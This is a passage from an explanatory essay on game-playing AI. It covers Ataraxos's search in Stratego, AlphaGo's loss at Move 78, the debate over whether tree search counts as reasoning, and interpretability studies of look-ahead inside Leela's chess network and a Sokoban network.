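Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which searches during play. Over three weeks, it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has all 20 games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

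Self-play trained two networks. One arranges the 40 pieces at the start, and the other chooses moves and estimates who will win. During training they played 163 million games, picking setups and moves randomly according to their own probabilities. After each batch, training raised the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowered the probability of those that turned out worse. It skipped moves whose results were close to what the network had predicted, which were at least three-quarters of the total, and skipping them made learning faster and better.

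Self-play can cycle between strategies in games with hidden information. A program learning rock-paper-scissors might switch from rock to paper to beat itself, then to scissors, then back to rock. Ataraxos avoids this with a penalty for straying too far from random play and with limits on how much each update can change the network. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

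Unlike AlphaZero, Ataraxos used no search in any of these games. It used search only afterwards, along with a third network, the belief network, which estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. This network was trained on more self-play games, where the true identity of every piece is available. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can learn not to place a second Marshal.

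To choose a move in a real game, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. With 20 legal moves, it generates about 50.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, it plays the move and then continues for 39 more moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. It estimates the value of each final position and averages the results for each legal move.
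4. It raises the probability of moves with high averages, but keeps the new probabilities fairly close to the move network's original ones. It then picks a move at random according to the result.

The new probability of a move with average value q and original probability π is proportional to

(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where ρ is the probability of the move under random play. Suppose there are two moves with equal ρ. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the search gives them values of 0.10 and 0.15, on a scale from −1 to +1. B's new probability is then about 0.82. If B had started at 0.001, the same advantage would raise it to only about 0.02.

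Each simulated game is a single line, with no branching after the first move. The search compares first moves and never checks every reply, so it can't prove that a move wins. Sokota and colleagues tested several versions against each other:

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces estimated as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
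| Search with the belief network | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Search with the belief network, but no penalty for departing from the move network | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 67 percent against the network alone, compared with 2,130 points in AlphaGo Zero. Elo differences tend to be smaller in Stratego because good players have to randomise, but match results give more direct evidence that the network is strong by itself. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the network without search beat three leading players over 50 games each, including Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series against Niemeijer by 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

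The last row of the table resembles the Sokoban result. A search that relied entirely on its own averages played much worse than the system did without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search learned to exploit quirks of the move network, which plays the opponent in every simulated game, and that real opponents don't share those quirks.

### Elimination or frequency

A Stratego player can work out some hidden pieces with certainty. Bombs and Flags never move, so a piece that has moved is neither. If the opponent's last three hidden pieces are a Flag, a Bomb and a Miner, and one of them moves, it must be the Miner. This is logical deduction, and it holds whatever the opponent's habits are.

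The rules don't determine which of the other two pieces is the Flag. But if the piece in that corner was the Flag in 80 percent of similar training games, a well-trained belief network would output a probability near 80 percent. A player who knew this could put a Bomb there instead.

Ataraxos uses both kinds of inference. Its programmers supplied the elimination by giving the networks the probability that each opposing piece is of each type, calculated as if the opponent had chosen the setup and all the moves at random. Any type the rules exclude gets a probability of zero. The networks also receive records of behaviour, such as whether a piece has fled from a known Major or passed up a chance to attack, but they can learn what such behaviour usually means only from earlier games.

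The belief network therefore estimates frequencies and relies on people to program the elimination. The Elo table roughly shows how much each contributes to the search. Search with the random-play calculation adds 53 points, and the learned frequencies add another 70. The margins of error are around 40 points, so the exact split is uncertain. Either way, most of the playing strength comes from the move network, which can also learn from the same inputs.

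The frequencies also describe Ataraxos's own play, because the belief network was trained only on that, and people arrange their pieces differently. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it handle unfamiliar opponents, but its estimates can still be wrong for players with different habits. The deduction about the Miner can't fail in this way because it doesn't depend on a player's habits.

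### Where guided search misses forced lines

A search can lose to a short forced sequence even while it looks much further ahead elsewhere. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) tested how UCT, an older tree search without priors, handles shallow traps, which are positions where a wrong move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. Such traps were common in chess but unlikely in Go. Minimax found them, but UCT missed them and spent much of its time exploring lines far deeper than the trap.

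Part of the reason is that the search averages the values of the replies it tries. Suppose White makes a losing move and Black has 30 replies, of which one wins by force and the others leave the game even. After one visit to each reply, White's average is −1/30, or about −0.03, although the true value is −1. This assumes the search scores the winning reply correctly on its first visit. If Black has to find several exact moves in a row, the winning reply will look ordinary until the search has found most of them.

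Good priors help search a great deal. When the Chessformer network failed a puzzle, it ranked the correct move second 71 percent of the time, according to Miłosz and colleagues. A search would normally try the second-ranked move within a few passes. It may miss the correct move in the remaining cases, where the network gave that move a very low probability.

Go has long forced lines too. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early because the same step repeats until the zigzag reaches the edge or another stone. AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in training, well after it had learned much subtler ideas. A person who knows the pattern can skip to its end, but a tree search has to go through it move by move.

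The most famous failure is AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol after Move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. The move's low prior may explain why AlphaGo allowed it. But Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, Move 79. The low prior doesn't explain that mistake, because every pass of the search then started from a position that already included Lee's stone.

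Hassabis added that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 percent chance of winning at Move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only around Move 87. The error must therefore have been further down the search tree. The search may have neglected Lee's best follow-up moves, or it may have reached the right positions and misjudged them. If Hassabis is right that Move 79 was the mistake, Lee's Move 78 wasn't a forced win, and AlphaGo could have kept its lead with a better answer. It fell into something like a shallow trap, and such traps are supposed to be rare in Go.

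More search would probably have helped here, since AlphaGo corrected its estimate eight moves later. But it doesn't fix every weakness, because later Go programs have blind spots that remain even with very large searches.

### How far "it is only tree search" fits

The phrase could refer to search during play or to search during training, and the programs differ on both.

| Program | Search in training | Search during play |
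|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | yes | yes |
| MuZero | yes | yes, but it matters little in many tasks |
| Search-free chess networks | a searching program supplied the training data | no |
| OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, DeepNash, the Generals.io program | no | no |
| Ataraxos | no | yes, along single lines |

AlphaGo Zero comes closest to fitting the claim that playing strength comes only from search. Without search, the program drops from far above every human to below the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It also needed search during training to learn what it did. But its strength doesn't come from search alone, because in a game as large as Go, search needs learned move probabilities and position values to be useful.

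The description "learned patterns combined with tree search" is false of how the search-free chess networks play, but largely true of where their skill came from. For OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, DeepNash and the Generals.io program, it is false of both. Their results show that self-play or imitation can produce expert and sometimes superhuman play without tree search in training or play, though a network that goes straight from observation to action gives no visible sign of deduction either. Ataraxos is close to this last group because its network had already beaten the world's best at Barrage without search, although adding search made it stronger.

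## Whether guided tree search counts as reasoning

AlphaGo and AlphaZero look ahead when they play, but people disagree about whether to call this reasoning. Even AlphaGo's makers describe the program very differently. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, a DeepMind engineer calls it "really a very, very simple program". Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, largely agrees and adds that most of its parts are familiar to students in an ordinary reinforcement learning class. But Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, argued in October 2026 that AlphaGo could reason and that today's language models can't.

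Both could be right, since a simple procedure might still be reasoning. There is no agreed definition that would settle it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled". In practice people apply at least four different criteria:

- The system works through explicit steps that someone could inspect.
- It reaches only valid conclusions, which must be true given the rules.
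- It covers every case that its conclusion is about.
- It can reuse the same steps on new kinds of problem.

A system can meet the second criterion without the third, or the reverse. If a search finds checkmate after one careless Black reply, it has validly shown that White wins against that reply, but it hasn't covered the others. If it tries every Black reply but relies on a bad estimate of each resulting position, its conclusion may still be wrong.

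### Planning and Move 37

AlphaGo's builders usually call the search planning. The MuZero paper, which Silver and Hassabis co-wrote, has "planning" in its title, and Hassabis credits Move 37 to foresight. Planning means comparing the likely consequences of actions before choosing one. A traveller who compares two train routes by their usual delays is planning, but hasn't proved that either train will be on time. Tree search is designed to plan in this sense, but such planning satisfies only the first criterion.

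The developers' boldest claims are about learning, not deduction. In the AlphaGo Zero paper's conclusion, which Marcus quotes in full, Silver's team wrote that the program had rediscovered much of what people know about Go.

Graepel goes further in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *Don't Be Fooled: LLMs Don't Reason*. According to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he applies the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking to AlphaGo. The policy network supplies the intuition and the search supplies the deliberation. The policy network gave Move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so AlphaGo would never have played it on intuition alone. The search found that the move led to a better position.

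This is probably right about how AlphaGo came to play the move, but it overstates the search's role in establishing that the move was good. The policy network had learned from human games, and the 1 in 10,000 was an estimate of how likely a human was to play there, so the low number meant that the move was unusual, not that it was bad. The search then had to evaluate the positions that followed, and the stone only became useful about a hundred moves later. No search could check all the replies over that distance, so much of AlphaGo's evaluation of Move 37 also came from learned estimates. Graepel accepts that both parts were necessary, since brute-force search doesn't work for Go.

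Graepel also argues that a general reasoning system should keep a record like AlphaGo's game tree, showing what it has established, what it doubts and what it has ruled out. The game tree contains every line AlphaGo has considered, with the networks' judgement of each position, and AlphaGo updates it as the search continues. Graepel thinks language models have no such record, don't separate what they know from how they use it, and often make up their explanations after reaching an answer.

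AlphaGo does well by these standards. Anyone with access to the tree can inspect it, the search code is separate from the networks, and the chosen move follows from the visit counts. But if the value network rates a position at 0.3, the tree shows how that number affected the choice of move, not how the network produced it. An engineer could trace a blunder to a bad estimate, but would have to study the network itself to find out why the estimate was bad.

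The essay also serves a commercial interest, because Graepel has founded a London AI lab called Metis Reasoning (Constantin, 2026). Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, praised the essay and holds that real reasoning must involve search. If explicit search is enough, however, the chess computer Deep Blue was already reasoning in 1997, when it evaluated 200 million positions per second and looked six to eight moves ahead. It even had a better claim to deduction than AlphaGo whenever its minimax search reached the end of the game. Graepel distinguishes the two by AlphaGo's learned judgement, which made the search workable in Go but doesn't make AlphaGo's conclusions any more certain.

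### Imagining a move before playing it

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for animals. In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stepped on it to hold it, and pulled again, reaching the food after 30 steps without error. Researchers who call this insight think the bird can simulate the sequence before trying it and understands properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that also apply to other problems.

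Halina concludes that AlphaGo has the first ability and lacks the second. It can use search to evaluate a move without playing it, reject the move if it turns out badly, and try moves that were never rewarded in training. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of "Popperian creatures", which test their ideas internally before acting on them.

We know that AlphaGo runs simulations because its programmers wrote them, but it is hard to tell whether an animal has simulated anything. In 2002, a crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, which seemed to be a planned solution to a new problem. Researchers later found that wild crows of the same species make hooked tools naturally, and Betty had sometimes tried to use the wrong end.

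There is more doubt about what the simulation achieves. Halina says insight includes knowing, before acting, that a solution will work. A raven that imagines the whole sequence has imagined getting the food. AlphaGo's simulated lines mostly stop at positions that are still undecided, so when it moves, it usually has only an estimate of whether the move will work. Halina also says that the search's preference for rarely visited moves lets AlphaGo go beyond its training. This is true, but the search may still never visit moves with very low priors.

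The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a related account of imagination in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. He starts from David Hume's idea that the imagination recombines material from experience, and compares this with neural networks that generate new images or possible future situations. MuZero fits this account better than AlphaGo because it searches with a model learned from experience, although some of the move sequences it considers may be illegal.

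Halina argues against the second ability by pointing to small changes to the rules of Go. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. In the Korean variant bangneki, the loser pays a fixed amount for every ten points of the losing margin. Human Go players can usually adapt to such variants, but AlphaGo can't play them successfully.

If programmers changed only the scoring and left the networks alone, the search would score finished games of Tibetan Go correctly. But the value network would still judge unfinished positions by the ordinary rules, and the policy network would still neglect the corner points, which are usually poor moves. The problem would be worse in Bangneki, because the value network estimates who will win and not by how much. The search procedure would carry over to either variant immediately, but without the learned judgement that makes it effective.

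### What the programmers built in

Marcus approaches the question through innateness, and writes the abilities of an animal or a machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate, but its programmers supplied the tree search and the rules. Marcus therefore takes its success as evidence for building in the right machinery, and considers this hybrid of learning and tree search close to what AI researchers should build.

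Marcus makes a strong argument that learning alone didn't produce everything AlphaGo Zero does, but this doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero can't reason. The four criteria concern what an ability is, regardless of where it came from. A proof checker, for example, learns nothing, and its conclusions are still valid.

Strong play doesn't always require a built-in tree. The move network in Ataraxos has beaten leading players at Barrage, the smaller version of Stratego, without search in training or play. Marcus's 2018 claim that DeepMind had been "unable to succeed in complex board games" without built-in trees is also out of date.

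Marcus thinks people probably learn to work out "if I go there, and you go there" by combining what they know about time, causes and other people's intentions. They can also use this knowledge to answer questions about a Go board that AlphaZero can't, such as whether the position is symmetrical, whether there are more black stones than white, or where to play to lose territory deliberately.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, explain this flexibility by separating pattern recognition from model-building. A system that recognises patterns predicts a label or a reward, while one that builds models can also explain what it sees, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. AlphaZero belongs partly in the second group because it plans with tree search, although programmers supplied its model of the game. MuZero, which came three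 years after the paper, learned its own model, so it meets the paper's glossary definition of model-based learning.

It falls well short of the rest of what they ask for. They want models that represent causes and support explanation, made of parts that people or machines can recombine for new tasks. MuZero's hidden states could omit the number of black stones on the board, as long as this didn't affect its predictions.

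Lake and colleagues see pattern recognition as compatible with reasoning. They suggest that a mind can learn to predict the result of a slow inference and so skip the intermediate steps. AlphaZero's training works in much the same way, because the network learns to predict which moves a search will favour.

### Which criteria the search meets

The table compares AlphaZero's search with a minimax search that runs every relevant line to the end of the game.

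| Criterion | AlphaZero's search | Minimax run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps | yes, except inside the network | yes |
| Only valid conclusions | no, although its lines are legal and its finished games have true results | yes |
| Every case covered | no, only as visits go to infinity | yes, because pruning skips only moves that can't change the result |
| Reuse on new problems | the procedure carries over to other games, but the network needs retraining | the procedure carries over to other games of the same kind if programmers supply the rules |

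By these standards, the brute-force method looks more logical than AlphaZero. However, it cannot choose an opening move in Go because the search would take far too long to finish. AlphaZero finds a useful move within seconds, but it cannot guarantee that the move is correct.

Even within a single game, neither search can reuse a conclusion the way a person can. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen calls look-ahead "a very special form of hand-tuned logic" and complains that nothing connects it to the network's intuition. People can work out a local fight and then revise their view of the whole board. In AlphaZero, a search result changes the averages along the path that led to it, but the network's evaluation of other positions stays the same until the next round of training.

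Suppose a Go board has five separate fights, each of which can end in four ways. Someone who sees that the fights don't affect each other can study them one at a time and consider only 20 outcomes. A search through whole-board positions has 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of outcomes to cover, and many more lines of play because the players can switch between fights in different orders. A good network may still predict the right result, but the person knows why 20 cases are enough, and the search has no way to represent that reason.

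### Do chess masters do anything different?

One could object that human experts also rely on patterns and look at only a few continuations, so if this means AlphaZero doesn't reason, then grandmasters don't either.

The psychology of chess supports much of this. Starting in the late 1930s, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters differed from good club players mainly in considering better moves. They didn't look much further ahead, and typically mentioned only a few dozen positions. They also kept returning to the same line and taking it a little further, which de Groot called progressive deepening. A tree search similarly revisits a promising move and adds one more position each time. Later studies found that stronger players do search more deeply, so chess skill involves more than recognising good moves.

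In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were on random squares. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces as single units, as a reader remembers words instead of letters.

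Halina points to similar evidence that professional chess players use familiar methods to reduce the look-ahead they need. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", along with joseki, standard sequences that are supposed to leave both sides equally well off. These rules are useful but unreliable. AlphaGo often broke off a joseki early to play elsewhere, and benefited. It also introduced a sequence with repeated moves on the second line. People had trusted these patterns because they seemed to work, and a network gives a move a high prior for the same reason.

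So the objection refutes the claim that AlphaZero can't be reasoning because it uses learned patterns to narrow its search. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's conclusions are valid, since a grandmaster who checks three replies and trusts their judgment of the resulting positions hasn't proved anything either.

A human player who suspects a forced mate can stop relying on judgement and check every reply. Someone who notices the copying strategy in Nim can explain why it works for heaps of any size. AlphaZero uses the same averaging rule whether a position is unclear or one move from checkmate, and it has no step for stating a general rule.

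David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected to Graepel's essay, saying that its complaints about language models also apply to people. Nobody can inspect a person's beliefs directly, and people often invent explanations after the fact. According to 机器之心, Graepel replied that people reason poorly on their own, much better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that language models with similar tools should then count as reasoning too.

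AlphaZero's failure to prove results is partly a design choice. Programmers could change its search to mark a move as lost once it finds a forced win for the opponent, and a position as lost once every move from it is lost. The program would then prove some results instead of estimating them by averaging. It would be harder to make it discover a general rule, such as copying the opponent's moves in Nim, because self-play rewards it only for winning, not for finding a reason that covers every case.

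## Look-ahead computed inside the network

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search to look ahead. A single pass through its neural network, which people usually describe as trained intuition, involves many layers of calculation. Training could have taught some of these layers to perform a kind of look-ahead that nobody programmed.

Playing strength can't show whether a network computes look-ahead internally, so researchers have examined the calculations inside networks, mainly Leela Chess Zero's chess network and one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

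### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

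In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 with checkmate. The rook move is the third move because the researchers count each side's moves separately. A network that chose the knight move by looking ahead would need to represent the rook on h4 before anyone had moved it there.

Jenner and colleagues searched for positions that call for look-ahead among 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known principal variation. They discarded puzzles that a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, had a reasonable chance of solving. They also required the strong network to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 percent, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. The remaining puzzles, about 22,500, are unusual positions, so the results don't show how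 often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

The main test was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by those from the changed position. If the winning move became less likely, the network had been using information in the activations that were replaced.

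Many changes to a chess position, such as putting an enemy pawn where it can capture the moved piece, would ruin a move for obvious reasons. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that affected the strong network but barely affected the weak one.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50 percent to 37 percent. So in the example, the network's preference for moving the knight to g6 depends heavily on what it has stored at h4.

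This alone doesn't prove look-ahead, because h4 could matter for some simpler reason. The second line of evidence concerns how information moves between squares. A transformer moves it with attention heads, each of which has a 64-by-64 table of weights that control how much each square receives from every other. Leela's network has 360 heads, so it has about 1.5 million of these weights.

One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues tested this connection by ablation, which means setting part of a network to zero. Removing the single attention weight for this connection lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together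 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces: 22 resemble knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers blocked the information leaving that move's landing square only in the heads that matched the piece about to arrive there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the network works out consequences, because it uses rook-like connections from a square where no rook is standing yet.

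The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a small model trained to predict the landing square of the third move from the network's activations. It was 92 percent accurate, compared with 15 percent on activations from an untrained copy of the network. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the patching and ablation results provide evidence that the network uses it.

The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Both moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before selection, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other selected puzzles, the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The mechanism Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be partly specific to sacrifices.

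### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, the three moves land on three different squares.

The network handles these types differently. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no single head stood out in 123 puzzles. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more important when it didn't. If the network has a general method for looking ahead, that method involves more than these heads.

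Part of the network's look-ahead mechanism seems reusable. When a sacrifice, recapture and follow-up occur at moves three to five of a line instead of moves one to three, attention head L12H12 appears to carry information back from the fifth move, as it otherwise does from the third. A rule that recognised only immediate sacrifices wouldn't do this.

Cruz also tested how far ahead the stored information extends. In seven-move puzzles, a probe predicted the seventh move's landing square better from the trained network than from an untrained one, but its accuracy was low. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth, and "seven moves ahead" can sound further than it is in ordinary chess terms. The low accuracy roughly fits the results of Miłosz and colleagues, whose related network solved far fewer of the longer forced mates.

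Jenner and colleagues had looked only at a single line of play. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave about half the probability to each of two first moves. For example, these might be a knight move and a queen move, each with its own follow-up. In such a puzzle, patching the landing square of the queen line's follow-up often made the knight move more likely. This would be expected if the network evaluated each first move partly by the moves that could follow it. The effects were modest, though, and a tree search examines far more than two competing lines.

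The evidence is weakest for the opponent's moves. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's moves, neither study found that patching that square had much direct effect. Cruz's probes suggest that the network contains information about the replies, and Jenner and colleagues point out that the replies in their puzzles were usually obvious. Even so, the experiments only show the network using the player's own future moves. They don't show it checking every reply, as a proof would require.

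### Solutions found and then overridden

A network that can look ahead to a winning line doesn't always play the winning move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of positions where Leela's network doesn't. They used a method called the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point, then passed the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities.

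They played these shortened networks against each other. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| none, only the encoded position | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 11 and then doubles. The rise begins near the layer where attention head L12H12 carries information back from future moves. This suggests that look-ahead contributes to the rise, but other things also change in those layers.

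The network's top move can change several times between layers. In one puzzle, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3 and then mating with a rook on h6. The knight move is the top move at layer 6, with 27 percent. By layer 9 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it is an immediate rook move to h6. The knight move returns to the top at layer 13 and ends with 88 percent. The early layers favour captures, and the middle layers favour checks.

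Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer ranks the correct first move highest but the final output does not. Selecting puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network gave more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played.

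The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these positions, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the positions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 86 percent of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

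Look-ahead may not have produced the correct move in all of them. Most of the solutions are captures or checks, which the earlier layers tend to favour anyway. The researchers therefore took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, and cut the special connection in L12H12. The correct move lost first place in 30 percent of them, compared with 10 percent when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Cutting a matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 percent. Information can take other routes, so these figures are minimums, but simpler explanations remain possible for many of the puzzles.

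#### What the value estimate adds

Leela's value estimates come from another part of the same network, the value head. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the player's winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. To get these estimates, a program has to make each move on a board and run the network again on the resulting position, so they don't show that the network had already identified the correct move when it chose another.

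The value head also fails to identify the puzzle position as winning. On average, it gives the player a 22 percent chance of winning, 42 percent of drawing and 36 percent of losing. After the correct move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 76 percent. So the network evaluates the resulting position fairly well when given that position as input. But its internal look-ahead doesn't reliably use this evaluation to assess the original position, whereas one step of ordinary external search does.

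#### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers override the solutions because those layers favour safe moves. They tested this with four quantities from an older version of Stockfish, which used hand-written formulas to score each king's safety and each side's threats. Earlier layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

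To test whether this preference caused the errors, they used steering, which changes a network's output by shifting its activations in a chosen direction. They calculated a direction that would make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and applied it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or its strength.

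Puzzles reward aggression, so any push towards sacrifices and checks should solve more of them, whether or not the network had found the solution in an earlier layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34 percent of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover hidden answers. It solved 519 puzzles that the network had missed and lost 129 that it had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. Sandmann and colleagues found that a simple preference for captures, checks and sacrifices explained some of the gains, but three of their four safety measures worked better than this preference would explain. There is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors, but the 71.7 percent figure does not measure how many solutions caution alone had suppressed.

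The final layer still adds about 600 Elo points in full games, where avoiding sacrifices is usually right. It makes the network worse mainly in rare positions where the sacrifice works, and tree search can correct it there. The next table shows how often Leela plays the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles as it searches more positions. The right-hand column uses the move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer.

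| Positions searched | Normal network | Probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, it put 93 percent of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. The network had probably not been trained on them, and it applied a preference that had worked in other positions.

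### Plans in a Sokoban network

Planning is easier to see in Sokoban, a single-player game, because plans appear as routes on a grid. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network had no tree search and no built-in simulator to try moves in. Its three layers ran three times before each move, and its memory carried over from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of new levels from the standard set. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84 percent in the same tests.

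Guez and colleagues argued that a system should count as planning if it behaves like a planner, regardless of how it works inside. One sign of planning was that their network did better with extra time. When they made it stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. It also handled levels with seven boxes after training on four, and its performance fell by only 3.5 percent. A network that had memorised whole levels would struggle to do either, but one that had learned a large set of flexible rules of thumb might manage both.

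Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this kind. To count it as planning, they required the network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to work out the answers itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board directly. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing.

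The routes also changed in ways that resemble a search. Several grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take these replacements as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence is the weakest part of their case because it rests on selected examples rather than a count of how often the network replaces bad plans.

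The evidence that the network acts on its plans is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. A probe learns a set of numbers, w, for each possible answer, such as "down" or "never". To write that answer into the network, they added w to the activations g of a square:

new g = g + w

The researchers added numbers to the network's activations that represented "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random numbers of similar size.

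| What the researchers wrote | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random numbers instead | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random numbers instead | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

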